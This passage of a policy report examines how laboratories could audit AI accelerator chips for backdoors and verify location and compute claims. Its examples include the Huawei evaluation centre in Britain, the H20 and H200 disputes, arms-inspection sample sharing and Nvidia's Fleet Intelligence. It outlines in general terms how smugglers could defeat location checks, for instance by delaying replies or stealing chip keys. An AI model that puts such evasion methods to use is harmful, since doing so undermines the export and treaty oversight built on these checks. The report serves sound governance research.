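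The card industry partly solves this problem by evaluating products in layers. One laboratory evaluates the chip, and another can then use those results to evaluate the card's operating system on top of it, without repeating the work. Accelerator evaluations could follow the same pattern, starting with the root of trust, then adding the firmware, then the server. Each extra layer would need its own security target, and a change in a lower layer could invalidate the results above it.

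Card laboratories are also used to testing devices against attacks by the people who hold them, which is how a smuggler would try to defeat a location check. But their methods would need changes. A bank card draws very little power, while an H100 can draw 700 watts, so the equipment that recovers secret keys by measuring a card's power use won't work on an H100 without modification. Cloud customers may also share an accelerator, and one could spy on another using only software.

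Some claims about an accelerator, such as its location, depend on things outside the chip. In a timed location check, a landmark sends a signal and waits for the chip's signed reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that returns after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by stealing its key and answering from a machine near the landmark. The laboratory would have to test how hard the key is to steal and how much an untampered chip's reply time varies. Each extra millisecond of delay the regulator tolerates allows the chip to be another 150 km away.

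A meter that counts calculations for an AI treaty needs tests that have no equivalent in card schemes, because a bank card does not have to report how much work it has done. The laboratory would run many kinds of AI workload, compare the meter's count with the true figure, and look for ways to hide work, such as splitting it across thousands of chips. Someone would first have to write a protection profile that specifies how accurate a meter or location check must be.

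Common Criteria evaluations can also miss trojans inserted at the foundry. Evaluators inspect the factory's security, but they do not normally take a finished chip apart and compare it with its layout. The company under evaluation also supplies the samples. A chip scheme would need to add independent sampling, as well as imaging for high-risk products.

Imaging has few commercial buyers, but a publicly owned laboratory could provide it under the same scheme, because accreditation depends on competence rather than ownership. The EU's Cybersecurity Act allows publicly owned laboratories but requires documented independence from the national authority that supervises certification. A government could license private firms for firmware reviews and attack testing, which already have customers, and keep one public laboratory for imaging.

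## Security clearance and acceptance by other countries

Choosing among the four forms does not settle whether a chip laboratory's engineers should hold security clearances. Clearance would give them access to secret intelligence about attacks, which is an advantage of a government laboratory. Engineers without clearance have to start from published research.

Requiring security clearance makes the laboratory harder to staff, because few people can take an advanced chip apart and it excludes most of the foreign specialists who can. It also makes the laboratory's findings harder to trust. Cleared staff need permission before they publish anything that touches on secret material, and buyers in other countries may doubt that engineers who owe secrecy to one government would report a backdoor it had planted.

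### What clearance and export law require

In the United States, a person can get a security clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors them for a job that needs it. Investigators then look into the person's finances, criminal record, past conduct and foreign contacts, which can take many months. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify. A clearance holder may see a classified file only if a particular task requires it.

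The site needs a facility clearance of its own. Senior managers have to obtain personal clearances, and the government looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. Its questionnaire covers foreign shareholders, board members who are not US citizens, and any single foreign source that provides 5% or more of revenue. A foreign-owned company can still qualify if it hands control of the classified work to cleared US citizens, and some defence contractors operate this way. But an international laboratory funded equally by the United States and three other governments would get three-quarters of its income from foreign states. It probably could not pass without giving up the shared control it was set up to provide.

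Export law restricts a different set of people than clearance rules do. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a screen is enough, so letting an engineer from Taiwan open a chipmaker's layout file in Texas may require a licence. This depends on the file's classification and the person's nationality. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under these rules, although they normally can't get a clearance.

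| Employee | Secret briefings | A maker's controlled design files | Attacks on purchased chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared US citizen | Yes, if the task requires them | Yes | Yes |
| Uncleared US citizen or permanent resident | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other foreign national | Almost never | Sometimes only with a licence | Usually, if the work reveals no controlled technology |

Published information is exempt from these rules. So are the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists would ordinarily publish. A laboratory can lose the second exemption if it accepts national security limits on publication. The Associated Universities plan would run that risk because it includes a waiting period and a restricted channel for sensitive results. The fundamental research exemption covers only what the researchers produce, so a chipmaker's confidential files stay controlled even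 if the laboratory means to publish its findings.

### A laboratory in two parts

A founder who wants both classified intelligence and foreign specialists could divide the laboratory into two units with no shared staff. For example, an open unit of 60 engineers of any nationality could buy its own chips and publish its results, while ten cleared engineers work in another building with a separate network, budget and manager. Britain instead relied on cleared staff at the centre that examined Huawei's equipment.

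The open unit can send the cleared unit everything it produces, including raw images, firmware hashes and notes on failed attacks, provided the makers' confidentiality terms allow it. The cleared unit can send very little back, because a request to test one block of one chip would show the open unit, and anyone who saw its work plan, which part the government suspected. Intelligence agencies already write some reports with a "tear line", below which they put a version for people with less clearance. The cleared unit could likewise ask for broad tests and hide those requests among others. If it sent exactly 20 requests every quarter, filling any shortfall with tests drawn at random from a public list, nobody could easily tell which requests were based on secret information.

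For example, a secret report might describe a way to make one accelerator load old firmware when its power supply dips. The cleared unit would confirm the attack on a purchased device. Once an official with authority over the secret had approved the wording of the request, the cleared unit would ask the open unit to test the start-up checks of eight accelerators under unstable power. The open unit would not know about the tip, so if it found the flaw, the finding would be its own and its report would not mention a tip. It would warn the maker, wait 90 days and then publish the firmware version, an outline of the method and the effort the attack took.

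The decision is harder if the open unit finds nothing. The cleared unit can't give a hint, but it can ask for another round of tests, and the government can warn the maker privately. Meanwhile, the open unit should publish only that it spent, say, 30 working days on the attack without success. If it certified the chip as secure, one unit would be endorsing a device that the other could break. Withdrawing the certificate later without a public reason would reveal part of the secret. Dated test reports with a narrow scope avoid both problems.

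The government might also prefer to leave a flaw unrepaired. US agencies use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence and police work. A laboratory that reported flaws to this process would be supplying attacks on the chips it was supposed to protect. Its charter could require the cleared unit to report every flaw to the maker within a fixed time and have an outside inspector count the overdue reports. Some agencies would probably share less with the laboratory under these rules, and foreign governments could not check the inspector's count.

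A separate cleared unit seems worth the trouble for a laboratory that mainly serves US buyers, but a laboratory meant to support agreements between rival countries would do better without one. It could accept suggestions from any country's intelligence agencies, as it would from any other outsider, and publish only what its own engineers could demonstrate.

### The H20 dispute

In China's dispute with Nvidia, neither side had a laboratory that the other would trust. The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia made slower for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government still restricted it in April 2025, then promised in July to allow sales again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit documents.

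The regulator relied on American sources and cited no tests in its statement, as quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, and one of its backers, Representative Bill Foster, had said that many existing chips already contained the technology for location checks, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, a Vietnamese news report. Beijing could thus present tracking, which Washington wanted in order to prevent smuggling, as a sign of spying.

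An online account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV went further and claimed that hardware backdoors could shut the H20 down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. Tests could have resolved part of this dispute. An attack team can search for a command that disables the chip, and a firmware review can show what the chip's software sends to outside servers. But no laboratory can rule out a dormant trojan in a chip of that size, and Beijing had little reason to accept an American report.

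The dispute then moved to the H200, a more powerful chip. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, but weeks later Beijing reportedly told companies to pause their purchases. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* attributes the pause to industrial policy and describes a plan to require H200 buyers to buy a proportion of Chinese chips as well. Chinese authorities soon limited imports to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) mentions security fears and bargaining with Washington as other possible motives.

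Some buyers close to China's military seem to have accepted the risk. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records. It found that at least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States has blacklisted for military ties. In some tenders, the buyer asked for Nvidia chips or for chips with matching specifications. The records don't show what the suppliers delivered, and some of the bids may predate the summons.

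By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 16 November the Trump administration moved to tighten its own checks on chip exports. A day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. The company did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A trusted audit for backdoors might not have changed much by then, because a country that wants to build up its own chip industry has reason to refuse even foreign chips without backdoors.

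### Rules about whose laboratory counts

The United States already requires independent tests of some chips exported to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Commerce Department export rule, a laboratory must review every shipment of H200-class chips before it leaves the country. The laboratory can test a sample that it chooses itself. It must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the deal. No company based in China, or in another country on the same US restricted list, may control the laboratory.

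The bureau said in its announcement that the tests are meant to verify "performance and security". But the examples in the rule are all measures of performance, such as processing speed and memory bandwidth, so a chip with a backdoor could presumably pass. The tests assure Washington that a chip is slow enough, but they don't show Chinese buyers whether anyone has altered it. The route may add to those buyers' suspicion, because American testers handle some H200s on the way from Taiwan to China. The chips travel through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

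China also relies on its own evaluators. In December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body that foreign researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security, published a list of 18 processors it judged secure and reliable. All came from Chinese companies such as Huawei, Loongson and Phytium, and government offices use the list when they buy computers. The list gives names and grades but no test report that an outsider could check. A foreign buyer has little reason to rely on it, much as a Chinese buyer has little reason to rely on a Pentagon laboratory.

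The most detailed American limits on foreign-controlled laboratories apply to those that test ordinary electronics, such as phones and routers, for the FCC. These laboratories check compliance with the FCC's radio rules rather than chip security. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) requires each laboratory to certify that no "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs it, and to report every holding of 5% or more. A 10% stake by such an entity is enough to disqualify a laboratory, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. Urbach (2026), writing for the news site Broadband Breakfast, reports that the FCC withdrew recognition from four laboratories in China in February 2026, including TUV Rheinland/CCIC, which carries the name of a German testing company.

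In April the FCC proposed to stop recognising laboratories in any country without a reciprocal agreement with the United States. The vote only began the process of writing such a ban, according to the FCC's *New Rules Streamline Approval Process for Devices Tested in Trusted Labs* (2026), although some headlines reported it as a ban. Of the 591 recognised laboratories, 126 are in mainland China or Hong Kong, and 27 of those belong to large Western testing firms, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. A basic test costs $400 to $1,300 at the Chinese laboratories and $3,000 to $4,000 at American ones. Under all these rules, recognition depends on who owns a laboratory and where it is, regardless of how carefully it tests. If governments treat chip audits the same way, a worldwide auditor will need separate laboratories in each bloc.

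### How arms inspectors share the testing

Nuclear and chemical inspectors face similar distrust, and their agencies deal with it by spreading the analysis across national laboratories. At enrichment plants, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up particles too small to see, taking several wipes from the same place. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, labels the samples with codes instead of names, sends them to laboratories in different member states, and keeps some in case of a dispute.

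States wary of an inspection system have more reason to accept it if its evidence can clear them as well as incriminate them. In 2003, environmental samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency revealed traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which said the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad. Pakistan eventually supplied parts for comparison, and in 2005 the agency reported that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the traces.

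The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also runs proficiency tests, in which laboratories have about two weeks to identify chemicals planted in samples. Laboratories must take a test at least once a year to stay qualified, and they fail if they report a chemical that isn't there. The OPCW sends samples from a real inspection to at least two qualified laboratories, together with clean samples and samples that contain a known chemical, so that it can detect contamination or guesswork. American, Russian and Chinese laboratories have all qualified, including military ones.

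No procedure can force a government to accept the result. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018, four OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the laboratories' work.

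Chips are harder to share than chemical samples. Inspectors can divide a liquid or take two wipes from one pipe, but imaging destroys the chip and leaves nothing for a second laboratory to test. A second chip made from the same masks can substitute for the first if the trojan is in the masks, but not if someone altered a single chip. Rival laboratories would therefore have to watch together as a chip is taken apart, and each keep the raw images, so that an accusation doesn't depend on one laboratory's word. The OPCW's strict standard for false findings would also have to be adjusted somewhat, because chip imaging normally produces false alarms.

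### Several states testing the same chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a network of this kind for a specific device. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside an AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could prove what the chip had done, or block uses that an agreement forbids.

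Someone other than the manufacturer, such as an international body, several member states or both, would test every guarantee processor at a randomly chosen site. Testers would examine about one finished device in 1,000 much more closely, and image some of those in detail. Customers would also receive randomly chosen devices, so an attacker could not count on buying up an altered batch.

Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 altered devices into production. The chance that the sample includes at least one is

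1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A footnote in the paper mislabels this formula as the chance of sampling none. With only 100 altered devices, the chance of finding at least one falls below 10%. If the test recognises an altered device only half the time, the chance falls from 63% to 39%. The laboratories would have to examine three devices in every 1,000 to raise it to 95% with a perfect test.

Sending chips to randomly chosen test sites works well when an attacker has altered a large batch. If the attacker controls one of three sites, three altered chips would all go there only one time in 27. But a single altered chip would go there one time in three. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful AI model from a protected system, and no affordable sample would reliably catch a single device.

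If two blocs can't agree on a single trusted design, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Every output would have to pass both processors, and the device would lock if they disagreed. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. In the paper's rough example, the duplication raises the extra cost from 5% to 10%. The two sides would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps two enclosures, one inside the other. This approach seems more promising than a larger sample because it limits the damage from a trojan that every laboratory has missed.

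*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes monitoring devices that states would attach to existing AI chips. The inspected country would worry that the devices might spy on it, while the inspecting country would worry that they might give false readings. Both countries would vet the same simple, open design, and the inspected country could oversee manufacture and take random samples apart. Inspectors would also check random devices for signs of later tampering.

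Time is another constraint, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To speed up the scan, Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer. At $30,000 per chip, the price they cite for an H100, 100 copies would cost $3 million. The method suits a trojan in the masks, which would appear in every copy. But if someone altered one layer of a single chip, the laboratory would have only a 1% chance of scanning that chip at the altered layer.

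Adding laboratories reduces only some kinds of miss. If three laboratories each miss half of all changes for unrelated reasons, such as dust, all three will miss a given change one time in eight. But if they use the same kind of microscope, all three would miss look-alike cells, and examining a larger sample would not help either. Adding one laboratory with a different method would help more than adding ten with the same method.

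Checking chips against an agreed reference design would miss a weakness in the design itself, because every chip would match the reference. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicions about Dual_EC and similar ones about DES, an older encryption standard. They expect that some states may insist on designing parts together from scratch, with a stated reason for each choice. Checking a distrusted designer's work afterwards is a large job. Baker and colleagues note that modern design software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores to design one chip and may not produce the same layout twice.

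A clean report from a national laboratory is weaker evidence than an alarm that others can reproduce. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider theft of a chip's private key the main security problem for location checks, but such a theft leaves no trace on the silicon. Testing also cannot reveal chips that a state makes in secret and never submits. A national laboratory might even find a usable flaw in a rival's chips and keep quiet so that its own country's spies could exploit it.

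### A blind trial between rivals

An experiment could show whether laboratories from rival states reach the same findings. A neutral organiser could send identical chips to laboratories in, for example, the United States, China, Germany and Singapore, and ask each to find the planted changes. As in the Bochum trial, the organiser could alter the reference layouts instead of the chips, so that every laboratory had the same mismatches to find. Some layouts should be left unchanged. An open-source design, made in an older process with a published cell library, would avoid most problems with export licences, though it would be easier to check than a current AI chip.

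If a laboratory found all 40 planted changes, the organiser could be 95% confident that the laboratory misses fewer than about 7% of changes of that kind. The 40 should include look-alike cells, to test whether anyone has a better method than the published ones. A state might hide its best techniques, so its laboratory might be capable of better even if it scored poorly.

The same trial could measure how much security clearance helps. Each country would enter two teams, and one would receive the sort of hint an intelligence report might contain, such as which block of the chip to examine. If the teams with hints found only slightly more faults, an international laboratory could do without clearances and lose little. A large difference would strengthen the case for a cleared unit. The trial would also need a separate round with faults planted in firmware, because a hint may help an attack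 team much more than it helps people comparing images.

Every government would have to agree beforehand to let the organiser publish all the scores, including those of the government's own laboratory. A government that refused would be unlikely to accept a rival laboratory's findings about its chips later.

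## Whether chip companies would cooperate

In a blind trial, the laboratories could study an open-source design, which anyone may inspect. But what a laboratory can find in a commercial accelerator depends partly on what the maker provides.

| Possible problem | White-box: with the maker's files | Black-box: with a purchased chip only |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the original design | Engineers can read the code and look for it | Usually invisible unless a test happens to trigger it |
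| Change made at the foundry | Images can be compared with the layout | Chips can be compared with each other |
| Backdoor in the firmware | Engineers read the source, rebuild it and match it | Engineers extract and decode the program, if encryption doesn't stop them |
| Weak defence against physical attack | The team finds weak points faster | The team can try the same attacks, but needs longer |
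| Unreliable location check | The team can read the method and test it | The team can test it from outside |
| Needed from the maker | Source code, build tools, layout, engineers' time | Nothing, if a dealer will sell the chip |

Comparing chips works if an attacker altered only some of them. A laboratory could buy a chip of the same model in each of five countries and image them all. If one differs, somebody may have tampered with it, or the maker may have revised the design without announcing it. A trojan in the masks would be in all five chips, so they would match. Engineers can also reconstruct a circuit from the images and work out what it does. In an accelerator, that is probably realistic only for a small block, such as the one that checks firmware at start-up.

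One advantage of black-box testing is that the laboratory examines the chips customers receive. Design files describe what the maker meant to ship, or what it wants the laboratory to think it shipped, so a laboratory with the files still has to buy some chips itself and check that they match the files.

### Britain's Huawei centre

The fullest public record of white-box testing on a distrusted supplier comes from Britain. In 2005 BT, the former state telephone company, chose the Chinese company Huawei as a supplier for its rebuilt national network. Officials worried that China could use the equipment to spy or cut services. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the products it sold in Britain.

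Huawei owned HCSEC and employed its staff. Parliament's intelligence committee objected in 2013 that a supplier policing itself would not reassure anyone. A government review then left the staff on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, the lead in appointing HCSEC's managers. The review also led to an oversight board, which began work in 2014. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and telephone companies had seats. The members were supposed to reach a consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if they couldn't.

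All HCSEC staff needed Developed Vetting, the highest British clearance, and new recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for it. HCSEC had 39 staff at the end of 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. That year they evaluated 42 products and four larger systems as the operators had set them up. They usually reported flaws to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but in rare cases, including one in 2019, they withheld the details from Huawei until Britain had protected its networks.

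Matching the software to its source code, known as binary equivalence, took years. HCSEC first tried in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had sent only the parts of the code that British operators had paid for. Huawei promised the full code and build tools in December 2016 and seems to have supplied the code from 2017. HCSEC had matched one product by the previous year's report, and eight product builds by the end of 2019. Each match was still a special project for Britain, and GCHQ's cyber arm doubted that Huawei would continue doing this.

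This was harder because Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and HCSEC had to analyse each operator's code separately. Huawei said the versions all belonged to one global product line, but the board had seen no evidence of that, so HCSEC could not rely on tests done in other countries.

HCSEC mostly found bad engineering. In 2019 it discovered critical flaws in fixed-line equipment, and Huawei's fix introduced a command that switched off other protections. An earlier review had found programmers giving unsafe functions the names of safe ones, which suggested that some were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it. GCHQ's cyber arm did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. A chip laboratory should expect to find many ordinary flaws for every suspicious one, and often to have no way to prove intent.

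The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. It had first lowered its assurance to that level in 2018. Its criticism was of Huawei's development process, and it rated HCSEC's analysts as world-class. It also said British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before.

Huawei cooperated with inspection more readily than with repair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence from headquarters each year and had no major concerns, but found that Huawei had been late with five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests. One of these delays held up a review. But Huawei took 18 months to start replacing an outdated operating system in its equipment, and by December 2019 it had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards. It had also promised to spend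 $2 billion over five years on better software development, but the oversight board had still not seen a credible plan.

US sanctions also caused problems that the testers could not fix. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies, and it later added Huawei's British subsidiary. HCSEC was part of that subsidiary, so it had trouble buying and moving some of its test equipment. The evaluations stayed on schedule in 2019, but the HCSEC Oversight Board wanted a more lasting solution. Huawei also began to replace American components. HCSEC expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence in the new products, which might limit how many it could examine.

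In 2020 a further US rule cut Huawei off from many foreign-made chips. Britain responded in July by banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordering the removal of existing 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The board had no input into that decision. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government has since abolished the board and replaced it with what the responsible department calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements". The board published a yearly report, and the new arrangements may not produce one.

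HCSEC mainly examined network software, so its record is most useful for firmware and much less useful for chip layouts. To have its firmware audited, an accelerator's maker would also have to supply complete source code and build tools, and the laboratory would face the same problem of having many versions to examine. Huawei could release its own code, but the layout of an Nvidia chip includes standard cells that belong to the foundry, so the foundry might have to consent as well. Huawei's ownership of HCSEC is the feature least worth copying, because although it made sharing code easier, it also exposed the inspectors to sanctions on the company.

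### Taking chips apart without permission

TechInsights, a Canadian company, buys electronics, takes them apart and sells reports on what it finds. In 2023 it examined Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, had made the processor with a more advanced process than many in Washington had thought it could use at scale. In 2024 it opened an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI accelerators, and found silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, which had said it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC alerted the US government and halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the silicon in the accelerator. In 2025 TechInsights found more TSMC silicon in the newer Ascend 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK hynix.

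TechInsights didn't need design files from Huawei, and the 2024 discovery changed what a major foundry was willing to ship. But working out who made a chip is much easier than showing that nobody has altered it. Circuit feature sizes and markings on the silicon may be enough to identify the foundry, while a search for trojans has to cover every cell.

In October 2025, days after the 910C findings became public, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list". The listing bars organisations and individuals in China from doing business with the company or giving it information. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because the ministry listed more than a dozen foreign organisations that day. A chip laboratory that published unwelcome findings could also lose its suppliers in a large market, so it would be wise to buy samples through dealers in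 several countries.

American law mostly allows this kind of work. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 prohibits copying a chip's layout to make a competing product, but section 906 lets people reproduce it to teach, analyse or evaluate it. China's rules on chip layouts contain a similar exception, but it did not protect TechInsights from the ministry. US trade-secret law also says that reverse engineering is not an "improper means" of learning a secret. A laboratory can therefore buy an accelerator, photograph its layers and publish its findings without much legal risk. It would not have this protection if it used a stolen prototype or leaked files.

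Firmware is legally riskier to study. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that decoding a program could be fair use if there was no other way to study its unprotected parts. But section 1201 of the copyright code separately bans breaking the digital locks on software. Good-faith security research has had an exemption since 2015, but the Librarian of Congress reviews the exemptions every three years, so a permanent laboratory would depend on repeated renewals.

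Contracts may be the biggest obstacle. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another appeals court upheld a software licence that banned reverse engineering. Accelerators need the maker's driver software to run, and licences for such software often contain a similar ban. The laboratory could be free to examine the silicon but break a contract by decoding the driver. Congress could solve this at little expense by making such clauses unenforceable against security tests by an accredited laboratory.

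### How the AI chip industry has responded so far

The best evidence of how AI chipmakers would treat an auditor comes from their opposition to location checks in the Chip Security Act. On 3 March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main US trade group, came out against the bill in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). It said it supported export controls but could not accept "blanket mandates" for mechanisms that were new, untested and possibly infeasible, and warned that rushing could undermine the world's trust in American chips. In July 2025 it had joined other industry groups in asking Congress to review technical feasibility thoroughly first, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

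Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been less doubtful in private. Infobae reports in Spanish that Representative Bill Foster, who backs the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said the company could comply but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". The fund accuses the trade groups of creating a catch-22 by opposing the use of the technology until somebody has proved it at global scale.

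Further evidence suggests that the checks are feasible. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that has promoted location checks, estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The checks would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. 500 servers would cost $12.5 million a year, roughly the price of 400 H100s. Even if these estimates are several times too low, the cost would be small for a company of Nvidia's size.

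The objection about trust is stronger. Transformer suggests that Nvidia's real worry is losing foreign customers who see any tracking as a backdoor, and China's questions about the H20 show that this problem is real. The industry is also divided. Some companies wrote to Congress in support of the bill and rejected the claim that it would hurt sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

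Both of the association's complaints are good reasons to have an audit. If the mechanisms are untested, somebody should test them, and foreign buyers have more reason to believe an outside laboratory than the seller. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Nvidia rejected proposals for kill switches in its chips and said that product security needs independent validation. A laboratory could reasonably ask the company to act on that statement by supplying its firmware source.

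### Nvidia's own location tool

Nvidia has offered its own software, Fleet Intelligence, instead of an outside audit. In December 2025 it presented the software as an optional service that customers would install to monitor temperature, power use and faults. It had also privately demonstrated a location feature, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

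The integrity check resembles the one that Caliptra makes possible, except that Nvidia makes the comparison. A small program on the customer's server collects signed measurements of the chip's firmware and settings and sends them to Nvidia's online service, which compares them with the reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware. Checks run daily or on request, and the customer sees a pass or a fail on a dashboard.

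The integrity check can reveal that a customer or a thief has changed the firmware. Because it compares the firmware with a reference, it cannot reveal a backdoor that was already there when Nvidia built the firmware. Customers can read the code of the program on their server to see what it collects and sends, but that tells them little about the chip's own firmware. Nvidia says the integrity check works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, so the tool can monitor them but can't verify their firmware.

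The software estimates a chip's location by measuring how long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to Chinascope, which cites Taiwan's Central News Agency. How useful this is depends on the distances. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return, while the round trip to a chip in Singapore might take one or two. But Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, and ordinary network delays could easily hide the resulting difference of one millisecond.

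A smuggler can also unplug the chip. The dashboard would then show a missing device, and somebody would have to visit the site to find out whether it was broken, in storage or on its way to China. Nvidia says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who refuse. It also has not announced a start date or an exact method for checking location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

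Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for suspected smuggling, show the weakness of relying on the seller. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after being obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed says it follows the law.

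Senator Elizabeth Warren gives a harsher account in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). She recalls Huang claiming to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and says some have reportedly turned up in Shanghai. This is an accusation, and the investigation is still open. Still, Nvidia inspected a customer whose purchases it depended on for revenue, and outsiders had no independent count to compare with the company's.

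An outside auditor could make Fleet Intelligence more reliable. It would rebuild the firmware from Nvidia's source code, calculate the reference values itself, and run its own landmark servers. It would also unplug some chips without warning to see how long Nvidia took to notice. The auditor would send its results to the Commerce Department, the public, and Nvidia at the same time. Nvidia's tool would still do most of the daily checks, since no laboratory could afford to do them for every chip.

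### Which levers each form could use

Huawei shared its source code because it wanted to sell in Britain. A chip laboratory would need similar leverage over chip companies, and its sources of leverage would depend on its organisational form.

| Form | Purchasing | Export licences | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Public contracts can require design files | The licensing agency can make an audit a condition | A statute can order makers to supply files |
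| Independent nonprofit | Works only if buyers ask for its reports | Works only if the agency accepts its reports | Can already buy and study chips, and a statute could give it access to files |
| Industry consortium | Large members can write reviews into their contracts | Works only if the agency accepts its reviews | Antitrust law limits joint refusals to buy |
| Licensed private laboratories | Public buyers can require a certificate | The agency can require a certificate | A statute can ban sales without a certificate |

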